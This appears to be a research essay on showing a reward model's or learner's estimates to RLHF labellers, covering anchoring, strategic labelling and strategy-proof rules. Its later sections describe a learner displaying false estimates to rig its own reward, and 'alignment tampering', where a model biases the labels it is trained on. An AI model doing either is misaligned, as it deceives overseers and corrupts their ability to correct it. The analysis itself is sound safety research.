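### Questions that reveal what a robot knows

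When a learner chooses which comparisons to ask for, its questions also give people an impression of what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to put away dishes. The robot knows where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that ends somewhere else. The answer would teach the robot about height, but the person would probably conclude that the robot still didn't know where the dishes go.

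Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question $Q$ that maximises

$$I(\theta^*;\, q \mid Q, b_R) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

The first term is the information that the person's answer $q$ is expected to provide about their preferences $\theta^*$, given the robot's current belief $b_R$. In the second term, $z^*$ summarises what the robot has learned. For each feature of the task, it contains the average value the robot would aim for and how much that value varies across the preferences the robot still considers possible. $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability that a person would assign to this summary after seeing the robot's recent questions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the robot values revealing information relative to gaining it, and when $\lambda$ is zero the robot considers only what it can learn.

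To calculate $b_H$, the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the options in a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\{-\|(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z\|^2\}$$

$\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and the spread of each feature across the options. Suppose the robot is certain that the dishes should end up at the stack, a distance of 0, and estimates the right height as 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question with two paths that both reach the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches this belief exactly. If the higher path instead ended at a distance of 1 from the stack, the question would be only 61% as likely to come from a robot with this belief. After three such questions, the relative likelihood would fall to 22%. Under this model, one misleading question does little damage, but the damage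 grows when several come in a row.

In a test of this model, 50 people watched videos of a robot's questions and correctly inferred which preferences it was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then simulated 100 users answering 20 questions each, for a robot arm and for a self-driving car. A robot using the combined objective learned about as fast as one that asked only informative questions, and it revealed what it had learned about as well as one that asked only revealing questions. Robots that asked only one of these kinds of question did no better on the other measure than a robot that asked random questions. But the simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed, so the simulation didn't test how well the method works when the model is wrong.

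Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task with each method. They found the questions from the combined objective easier to answer and more revealing than purely informative ones. After watching what the robot had learned with each method, they rated its behaviour no differently. With so few people, the study can't rule out a modest difference in either direction, but it gives no sign that the more revealing questions improved what the robot learned.

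The benefit appeared when people had to decide whether to stop teaching. In a follow-up with ten new people, the robot needed two to four answers to learn to stack dishes well enough. People who saw the combined questions usually judged it ready after about six. Those who saw purely informative questions never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12, although the robot would have performed well after either set.

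The combined questions did more than make the robot look competent, because people could also tell when it hadn't learned. In a sorting task, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who saw the combined questions recognised that it hadn't learned this preference but had learned the other two. People who saw purely informative questions were unsure about all three.

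Revealing questions might also expose mistakes the learner is confident about, which it would probably never raise if it asked only informative questions. For example, a question might show two paths that both stack the dishes in the wrong cupboard. The person would see the mistake immediately but couldn't correct it by choosing between the paths, so the interface would also need a way to reject both.

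### Correct numbers beside each comparison

A display can also put a number next to each option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a delivery van loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They taught people these rules and asked them to compare short stretches of driving. One group of 39 people saw the *partial return* of each stretch, the points the van earned during it. Another group of 43 saw its *regret*, which measures how far the van's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A control group of 42 saw neither. Each person compared between 35 and 50 pairs.

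Both numbers came from the true reward function, but they can rank options differently. For example, a van might start five moves from its destination. On one route, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. On the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. The first route has the higher partial return, but it leaves the van eight moves away and able to finish with 41 points at most. After the second route, the van can still finish with 45, the best possible total. The first route therefore has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0, which makes the second better by regret.

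Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people "Which shows better behavior?" without telling them to use the numbers on display. People's choices still moved towards whichever number they saw. In both groups, choices fitted the displayed measure significantly better than the control group's choices did (p < 0.01). The researchers concluded from their full results that the shift was not explained by the numbers helping people learn the scoring rules.

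The system also learned more from these choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to samples of different sizes from each group, using the assumption that matched the number on display, and checked how often the resulting driver came close to the best possible score. With partial return, drivers trained on choices from the group that saw the numbers did so more often than those from the control group at every sample size except the largest, where the two were equal. The pattern for regret was similar. This is good evidence that a display can make comparisons more informative, even when people can't choose the pairs.

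The experiment was a best case, however, because the numbers were always correct, so people who followed them became more accurate. If labellers followed a reward model's estimate as readily, the system would get its own guesses back as if they were independent judgements. The participants were also applying rules they had just learned, so the experiment doesn't show how a number affects someone's own taste in poems.

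In a second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of the two measures, then had them label pairs without seeing any numbers. People's choices again moved towards the measure they had learned. Labels from people trained to use regret led to better reward functions, but labels from people trained to use partial return did not, so labels that fit a system's assumptions more closely are not always better.

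People trained to use partial return kept using it in a new game with different rules, but those trained to use regret did not, possibly because the harder calculation had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted people's choices, though less consistently. Companies could use training or wording to make labels more consistent without showing an estimate, but they would still have to check whether the resulting reward model was better.

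### What is missing for language models

None of these experiments showed a live reward model's scores to people labelling a language model's answers. Li and colleagues came close by using TAMER, which predicts human feedback, but they displayed lines cleared and uncertainty rather than the predictions. Habibian and colleagues revealed a robot's real estimate, but indirectly, through the questions it chose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed numbers beside each pair, as an RLHF interface might, but took them from the true reward. A direct experiment would show a partly trained reward model's current predictions to labellers who have preferences of their own.

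Until someone runs that experiment, the other results are only a rough guide. The Tetris results suggest that labellers might work longer if they could see the model improving. But the number of lines cleared in Tetris doesn't depend on whether the trainer agrees with the program. The obvious equivalent in RLHF is the share of labellers' choices that the reward model predicts correctly, and labellers can raise that share by choosing what the model predicts. If Li and colleagues are right that people work to improve whatever number they see, showing labellers this number could raise agreement without improving the reward model.

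Revealing questions would avoid giving labellers a predicted winner to copy, but they would be harder to design for chatbots than for robots. A robot carrying dishes has a few measurable features, such as height and distance from the stack, while the qualities that make a poem good are much harder to list. A developer could start with one or two that are easy to measure, for example by showing pairs of equally cheerful poems that differ in length. Labellers might then realise that the model was unsure about length. They would probably miss this if the pairs came from a random batch, or if the questions were split among so many labellers that each saw only a few.

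## How a displayed estimate changes the answers people give

Experiments on showing people a system's value estimates are missing, but researchers have run similar ones on other tasks. When people saw a system's guess before sorting interview passages, rating films or checking facts, their answers usually moved towards it. This anchoring can make a system look more accurate than it is. People who know a system will learn from their answers may also misstate their views to change what it learns.

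### Labels that follow the suggestion

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people online to label passages from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 passages from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each passage, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus", and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw only the passage. Other groups also saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, either as a line of text, as text that named an AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form.

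People chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on the format. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group, but on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Naming an AI as the source did little to reduce the effect, since the three formats gave similar results.

These labels made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison.

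The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to show. The control group applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four passages, making it the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated. People who read GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. A health department using the second set of labels could reach a different conclusion about what persuades people.

People took 66 to 79 seconds per passage with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without them, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The assisted groups felt more confident in their answers. A company that looked only at its labellers' confidence and agreement would conclude that the suggestions had improved its data.

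Labelling a passage requires interpretation rather than taste, so research on recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or programme, is closer to preference labelling. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues showed people a predicted rating as they rated films. People tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes laboratory experiments in which viewers rated television programmes immediately after watching them, so they weren't relying on a faded memory. Their ratings still moved with the rating the system showed them, roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. If labellers behave the same way, a reward model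 will probably influence them more as they come to trust it more.

### What makes the pull stronger

Some kinds of help mislead people more than others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. They showed different groups different parts of this output, then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

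Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. With search results and quotations, their accuracy rose to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly but did not change significantly on the others (64.0%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but made people significantly worse on those it had got wrong. Of all the displays, only the search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy.

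An estimate such as "88% likely to prefer A" combines a verdict with a confidence level. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing both made people significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong, even without any reasoning. A verdict alone had no significant effect, but the difference between the two displays was too uncertain to show that a verdict alone is safe. A labeller comparing poems has no quotations to consult, so the nearest equivalent might be to point out something they can check, such as a line that breaks the rhythm, without naming a winner.

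Anchoring may also depend on how hard it is to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for which figures counted. The study had no group without suggestions, so people might have made some of the same errors on their own.

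Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but they spoilt fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make them noticeably more careful with the next seven either, so seeing a display make mistakes may do little to protect people from later ones, at least over a short session.

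Replacing people with AI judges might not avoid the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. Some requests included a note saying that the answer was a revision and giving an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they received the note. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71. The earlier score may not explain the entire drop, because the note also mentioned a revision and an attempt number.

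Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 business messages that an older system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. Telling it to ignore earlier results prevented a loss of accuracy on messages that the older system had got right, but didn't help in the one test with numerical scores. In one creative-writing task, seeing a note with an earlier score affected GPT-4.1, but the size of the score made almost no difference. The television viewers, by contrast, responded in proportion to the number they saw.

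### How anchoring feeds back into the estimate

A recommender system learns from ratings that its own predictions have influenced. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe this in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* as contaminating the system's later inputs. A reward model would have the same problem if labellers saw its predictions on their screens. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this, since no experiment has measured the real values for RLHF.

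Suppose labellers are comparing two answers, and $d$ is the true difference between their scores. The display shows the learner's current estimate of that difference, $e_t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds of labelling so far. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a labeller picks the better answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of $p_t/(1-p_t)$, called the log-odds, would equal $d$. With anchoring, it becomes

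$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = d + k\,e_t$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the display influences people's choices. At $k = 0$, people ignore the display. After each round, the learner discards its old labels and fits its estimate to the new ones, so $e_{t+1} = d + k\,e_t$.

Suppose the true difference is 1, so 73% of labellers would choose the better answer if they couldn't see the display. The learner's starting estimate of the difference is −2, which puts the worse answer well ahead, and $k$ is 0.5.

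| Round of labelling | Difference on display | Share choosing the better answer | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | −2 | 50% | 0 |
| **Second** | 0 | 73% | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 82% | 1.5 |
| **Fourth** | 1.5 | 85% | 1.75 |
| **Much later** | 2 | 88% | 2 |

Labellers look evenly split in the first round, and they end up looking 88% agreed. Their underlying preferences haven't changed at any point.

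In this model, when $k$ is less than 1, the initial error eventually disappears but the exaggeration remains. The estimate settles at $d/(1-k)$, which is twice the true difference when $k$ is 0.5 and five times when $k$ is 0.8. If $k$ is greater than 1, the estimate never settles, and a bad enough start can make it keep moving in the wrong direction. With $d = 1$, $k = 1.5$ and a starting estimate of −3, it would go to −3.5, then −4.25, and keep falling.

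Developers often keep their old labels, which would make this much slower. If the learner averaged the log-odds from all rounds so far, its estimate in the table's example would go to 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and would still approach 2. The early labels, which the wrong display had distorted, would also remain in the data.

Doubling every score difference doesn't change which answer wins, but it makes the minority who prefer the other answer look much smaller, at 12% instead of 27%. It also changes how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its starting point during this training. If every score difference doubles and the penalty stays the same, the penalty has half as much relative weight.

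The ranking of preferences can change too if people rely on the display more for some pairs than for others. Suppose labellers have a clear preference about accuracy, with a true difference of 1 and $k = 0.2$. Their preference about tone is weaker and less certain, with a true difference of 0.8 and $k = 0.6$. The estimates will settle at 1.25 for accuracy and 2 for tone, so the reward model will give the weaker preference the larger value.

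More labellers wouldn't solve this. Errors that vary randomly from person to person tend to average out in a Bradley-Terry reward model, but a shift that most people share does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this mathematical point about a different possible source of bias, the stress of labelling work. The paper presents no data of its own, but the point also applies to displayed estimates. If ten times as many labellers saw the same display, the developer's estimate would be more precise but would still include the shared shift.

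A developer who knew $k$ could subtract the display's influence. In the final row of the table, the labels have log-odds of 2 and the display contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, which leaves the true difference of 1. Even then, each label would provide only about half as much information about that difference as a blind label, because labels are less informative when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The developer would also need some blind labels to estimate $k$.

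### When agreement is not anchoring

People might agree with a suggestion because it is right. With 20 labels to consider, someone could easily overlook one that fits and recognise it when it is suggested. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out, because they judged GPT-4 against another group of online workers, and such workers often disagreed with one another.

Wrong suggestions provide a better test, because people who are helped by the display will accept only good suggestions, while people who are anchored by it will move towards bad ones too. The film raters moved towards inaccurate predictions, and several of the displays in the fact-checking study made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This is good evidence that anchoring happens, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement with GPT-4 came from it.

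The effect is harder to test for preferences because there is no answer key. A researcher could show one group the reward model's real prediction, a second group the opposite prediction, and a third group nothing. If the displayed difference were 2 and the other numbers matched the example above, 88% of the first group, 50% of the second and 73% of the third would choose the better answer. A bare number gives people no reason to prefer either poem, so a large gap between the first two groups would be hard to explain unless people were anchoring on the number or deferring to it.

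Experts may also be swayed by a displayed estimate. Kapetanovic and colleagues, summarising earlier research on people, note that anchoring occurs in courtroom sentencing and property valuation and persists despite expertise. Schroeder and colleagues do suggest that specialists, or people who know the community, might reject GPT-4's suggestions more confidently. AI sceptics performed better in Beck and colleagues' study, which shows that people differ in how readily they follow a suggestion, but not that experts follow it less.

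Jain and colleagues found that practice didn't protect people either. When they returned to the same pool of fact-checkers later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, quotations no longer helped the fact-checkers. The display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them significantly less accurate overall than working alone, because following unreliable advice reduced their accuracy more once their own judgement had improved.

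These fact-checkers were experienced online workers, not specialists, so the question remains open. To settle it, researchers would need to give specialists and ordinary labellers the same randomly chosen suggestions. For matters of taste, it isn't clear who the experts would be. The television viewers were the only authorities on how much they enjoyed a programme, but the displayed rating still influenced them.

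Agreement could also come from learning. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions said they understood the task better, and they may have learned what some of the labels meant. If so, they should later agree more closely with specialists on new passages without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test this. They included a few easy questions to check understanding, and people failed about as many with suggestions as without. But those questions could reveal only a complete misunderstanding of the task, not a subtler improvement. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving experiment, learning the rules didn't explain why people's choices moved towards the displayed numbers.

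A labeller who sees an unexpected prediction might reread the goldfish poems, notice a clumsy rhyme in B and change their mind for a reason they would still endorse the next day. Counting this as an error would be odd. Asking the labeller to judge the same poems a week later, without the display, would help to distinguish a considered change from a temporary effect of the display. But people may simply remember and repeat their earlier answer, so asking them to judge new poems with the same kind of fault would be a stronger test.

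Researchers also have to be careful about what they tell a comparison group that sees no display. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a box containing $1 and a closed box containing either $3 or nothing. People could take both boxes or only the closed one. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the closed box contained $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take that box alone, but didn't show them the prediction. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

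Even so, between 41% and 45% of people left the $1 behind in the first two studies, compared with between 15% and 26% when a random device had filled the box. Believing that an AI had predicted their choice changed what some people chose. The hidden prediction affected how much people earned, which usually isn't true of labelling, so the effect on labellers could be much smaller. But labellers who know that a reward model is predicting their choices may still answer slightly differently from people who don't know.

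### Answering in order to move the system

People also change their answers when they know a system will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

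Some participants believed that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. They changed how they played to teach it to make fair offers, even when only other people would ever play against it. Those who later played again still played differently, even after hearing that their responses would no longer train anything. So if a company asks its labellers to teach a model one week and give ordinary opinions the next, the teaching might affect the opinions.

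*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes an early version of the experiment in more detail. Participants received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less, but treated higher offers the same as everyone else did. Participants received a bonus of only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them about half a cent on average. The comparison with labelling still mostly holds, since a dishonest click usually costs a labeller nothing.

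These people may not have planned their answers to produce a particular result. In the university's article, Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests that they may have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having people train an AI to respond to offers, in some cases offers they would make themselves in a later session. A calculating player would have accepted low offers, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, so they seem to have relied more on intuition than on strategy.

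Both explanations mean that the training data differ from how people would otherwise behave. But only someone answering strategically needs to know the system's current estimates, and none of these studies describes showing people what the AI had learned. The studies are therefore evidence that people change their answers when they know they are training an AI, but not that showing them its estimates makes the change larger.

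People also deliberately steer AI systems outside the laboratory. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users set out to teach it racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's public replies would have shown those users whether their efforts were working.

### Why a display makes steering easier

Suppose ten people rate how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developer uses their average. The first nine ratings average 4, and the tenth person wants the result to be 5. An honest rating of 5 raises the average only to 4.1, while a strategic rating of 10 raises it to 4.6, closer to what this person wants.

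The tenth person can choose the right exaggeration only if they know roughly what the others have said, and a display of the current average gives them that information. If the other nine had averaged 6, an honest 5 would have produced an average of 5.9, and a 10 would have moved it further from 5, to 6.4. The best strategic answer would have been 1, which would have brought the average down to 5.5.

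The others can respond in the same way. If the first nine people all want 4 and can revise their ratings after seeing 4.6, they could each lower their rating to about 3.3. The average would return to 4, close to what honest ratings would have produced, but none of the ten ratings would reflect what that person really thinks. A developer who wanted to know how much people disagreed, or to build different versions for different users, would have lost the information needed to do so.

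Preference comparisons leave less room for exaggeration because labellers choose an answer without saying how strongly they prefer it. But they can still choose the answer they think is worse. Someone who dislikes flattery might choose a blunt, inaccurate answer over a flattering, accurate one to try to make the chatbot less flattering. Displaying the reward model's scores would help them decide when to do this, since a choice changes the scores more when it goes against the model's prediction.

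Steering can also hide anchoring from researchers. In the model above, people who push against the display have a negative $k$. If half of the labellers had $k = 0.5$ and the other half had $k = -0.5$, the display would barely change the overall results of a balanced comparison, even though it would distort almost everyone's answers. An experiment should therefore measure how each person responds to different predictions, as well as the average response.

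### Rules that remove the reason to exaggerate

A rule for combining feedback is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. The average isn't strategy-proof, as the tenth rater showed, but the median is, provided each person has one favourite level of formality and likes other levels less the further they are from it. If nine people say 4 and the tenth says 5, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the tenth person exaggerates and says 10.

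A drawback of the median is that it, too, disregards the tenth person's honest opinion. It also ignores how much people care. If six people slightly prefer a formality of 4 and four people find anything below 7 almost unusable, the median is still 4.

The problem is harder in RLHF, where labellers compare whole answers and the developer has to infer many preferences at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods aren't strategy-proof and that even one strategic labeller can, in the worst case, do a great deal of damage. It also proves that, in the worst case, any fully strategy-proof method must produce a chatbot that is worse than the best possible one by a factor equal to the number of labellers.

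The proposed compromise estimates each labeller's preferences separately and then takes a cautious version of the median. Under certain assumptions about the data, it is approximately strategy-proof and approaches the best result as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. It requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to estimate that person's preferences.

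These guarantees apply to people who calculate what is best for them. Treiman and colleagues point out that research on the strategic manipulation of learning systems has generally assumed people behave this way, but they often don't. A strategy-proof rule removes the reward for exaggerating, but it wouldn't stop participants from rejecting unfair offers on instinct, or labellers from drifting towards a predicted winner without noticing.

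### One person's assistant and a model that many people share

Steering is much less of a problem when one person teaches their own assistant, and it may even help. Suppose the assistant's formality is at 4, its owner wants 5, and the software moves halfway towards each new rating. An honest rating of 5 would move it to 4.5, and a second would move it to 4.75. A rating of 6 would move it to 5 immediately, and the owner could rate honestly from then on. The human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game similarly hides a slight preference to get a better result from the robot.

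The display helps here by showing the owner how far to exaggerate and when to stop. Without it, they might give several 6s and overshoot. Overshooting would harm nobody else, and the owner would notice the result the next time they used the assistant. The method depends on the software continuing to learn in the same way. If a later version refitted its estimate to all the stored ratings as though they were honest, it would treat the 6 as evidence that the owner wanted 6.

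When many people share a model, the same exaggeration takes influence away from others. In a group of 100 labellers, suppose 90 want a formality of 4 and say so, while ten want 5 but say 10. The average is 4.6, compared with 4.1 if everyone had been honest. The ten gained influence because they misreported, not because they cared more or had better judgement. The honest labellers can protect themselves only by misreporting too, and people who use the chatbot without rating it have no way to respond.

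## When the displayed estimate is wrong or shaped to please

People who resist anchoring and answer honestly can still teach badly if the display doesn't match what the learner will do. The mismatch may be accidental, because a score or a short summary leaves something out, or it may arise because training rewards the learner for showing people an estimate they like.

### From a reward model's score to a chatbot's behaviour

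The 88% beside the goldfish poems is a prediction about labellers. A labeller could easily read it as a prediction about the chatbot, and assume that it will now write poems like A. But what the chatbot writes also depends on how strongly training penalises it for straying from its starting point. If this training worked perfectly, the chatbot would give answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability

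$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot can write only poems A and B, and before training writes A 1% of the time. A scores 2 points more than B. The trained chatbot would write A 7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 36% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 97% with $\beta = 0.25$. The labeller would see 88% in all three cases.

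A reward model can score answers lower for having a feature and still make that feature more common when it is used to select answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then gave four independent reward models pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word. All four usually scored the answer without it higher. But when the researchers used the same reward models to pick the best of several answers from the language model, the share containing "AI" went up, because those answers were better in other ways.

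Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose one draft in five contains the word, and these drafts score 2.5 even after losing half a point for it, while the others score 1. If the software picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, it will pick one with the word 97% of the time. A display showing that the reward model deducts points for the word would be correct, but it would mislead people about what the system will produce.

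### What a summary leaves out

A written summary compresses thousands of judgements into a few lines. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for brevity when the request is a factual question and subtracts 1 point when it is for a story. If 80% of requests are factual questions, brevity adds 1.4 points on average, and "prefers short answers" is a fair summary. Someone who labels only stories, and likes them long, would read this and try to correct the reward model, even though it already penalizes brevity in stories.

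A summary can also hide how certain the learner is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game, a robot whose average estimate is 0.5 will make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, whether it is sure that the human values them equally or has no idea what the human wants. The summary "values both equally" would describe the average in both cases, but only the uncertain robot could still learn from a demonstration. The human would need to know which robot they had before deciding whether to keep teaching.

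### What a language model says about its own preferences

A developer could instead ask a language model what it values. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such answers are by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weights were +80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, he would turn down a flat with tall ceilings if it was too spacious. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never included the weights in the training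 data.

The researchers then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had picked up most of the preferences. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

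| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Original models, before any of this training** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| **After training on choices** | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **After further training on accurate reports** | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that explained the trained models' choices. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights, so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy. In the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. This training also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, such as how the models assumed Jean Valjean would choose a breakfast cereal. For those preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for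 GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These results are impressive, but a display this accurate would often mislead people. If both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about a third of the reports got the direction wrong, describing something the model avoids as something it seeks. At 0.74, it would be about a quarter. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at twice its true size would still get a correlation of 1. People aren't perfect at this either, and the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in research on human choices was about 0.80.

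The experiment doesn't show that the models were introspecting. Training on choices may have taught them a preference and a matching description at the same time. Later training could then change the choices but not the description, which would make the displayed estimate wrong. Both models also date from 2024 and were choosing on behalf of fictional characters, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a current model would report about its own values. A model's written reasoning isn't a safe substitute, because it doesn't always reflect what the model thinks (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

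### When a learner can influence what it learns

The errors so far have been accidental, but a learner could also have a reason to show a false estimate if it is trying to score well on a reward function that people are still teaching it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this problem arises, using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 points if that is the child's goal, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1 point if that is the goal.

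If the parents are certain to agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks, because the answer only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *uninfluenceable*, meaning the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't change.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child gets the easy goal by asking the mother. This process is *riggable*, because the learner's actions change which goal it can expect to end up with. The child would even give up 2 points to ask the mother, since 10 − 2 is still more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet losing those 2 points makes the child worse off by the standards of either career.

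A process can be *unriggable*, meaning that no choice changes the expected outcome, and still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the goal.

An unriggable process can go badly wrong, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which colour the learner plays, and the learner's goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the learner can swap the two goals without swapping the colours, so that its goal is always for its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so a display of the two probabilities before the toss would look the same whether or not the learner had made the swap.

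A display can make a learning process riggable if people tend to agree with what they see. Suppose labellers can ask for short answers, which are easy to write and would earn the learner 10 points, or carefully checked answers, which are hard to write and would earn it 1. Without a display, they are equally likely to ask for either, so the learner can expect 5.5 points. If 70% of labellers confirm whatever the display shows and the rest ask for the other kind, showing "short answers" raises this to 7.3 points, and showing "checked answers" lowers it to 3.7. A learner that maximised its expected reward would show "short answers" whatever it had learned.

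An ordinary reward model has no such incentive, because it is trained only to fit scores to labels that people have already given and isn't rewarded for changing future labels. The incentive appears if a language model writes its own display and is then rewarded based on how labellers react. A company could also create a weaker version by accident, for instance by trying several displays and keeping the one that labellers agree with most. Armstrong and colleagues give a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. For displays, the simplest protection is to learn only from blind labels, though displays that labellers saw earlier could still affect their answers.

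### Answers that carry a bias into the labels

Even without displaying its value estimates, a model can bias its own training data through the answers it gives people to compare. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. The model can do this without planning to, if undesirable features of its answers tend to accompany features people want.

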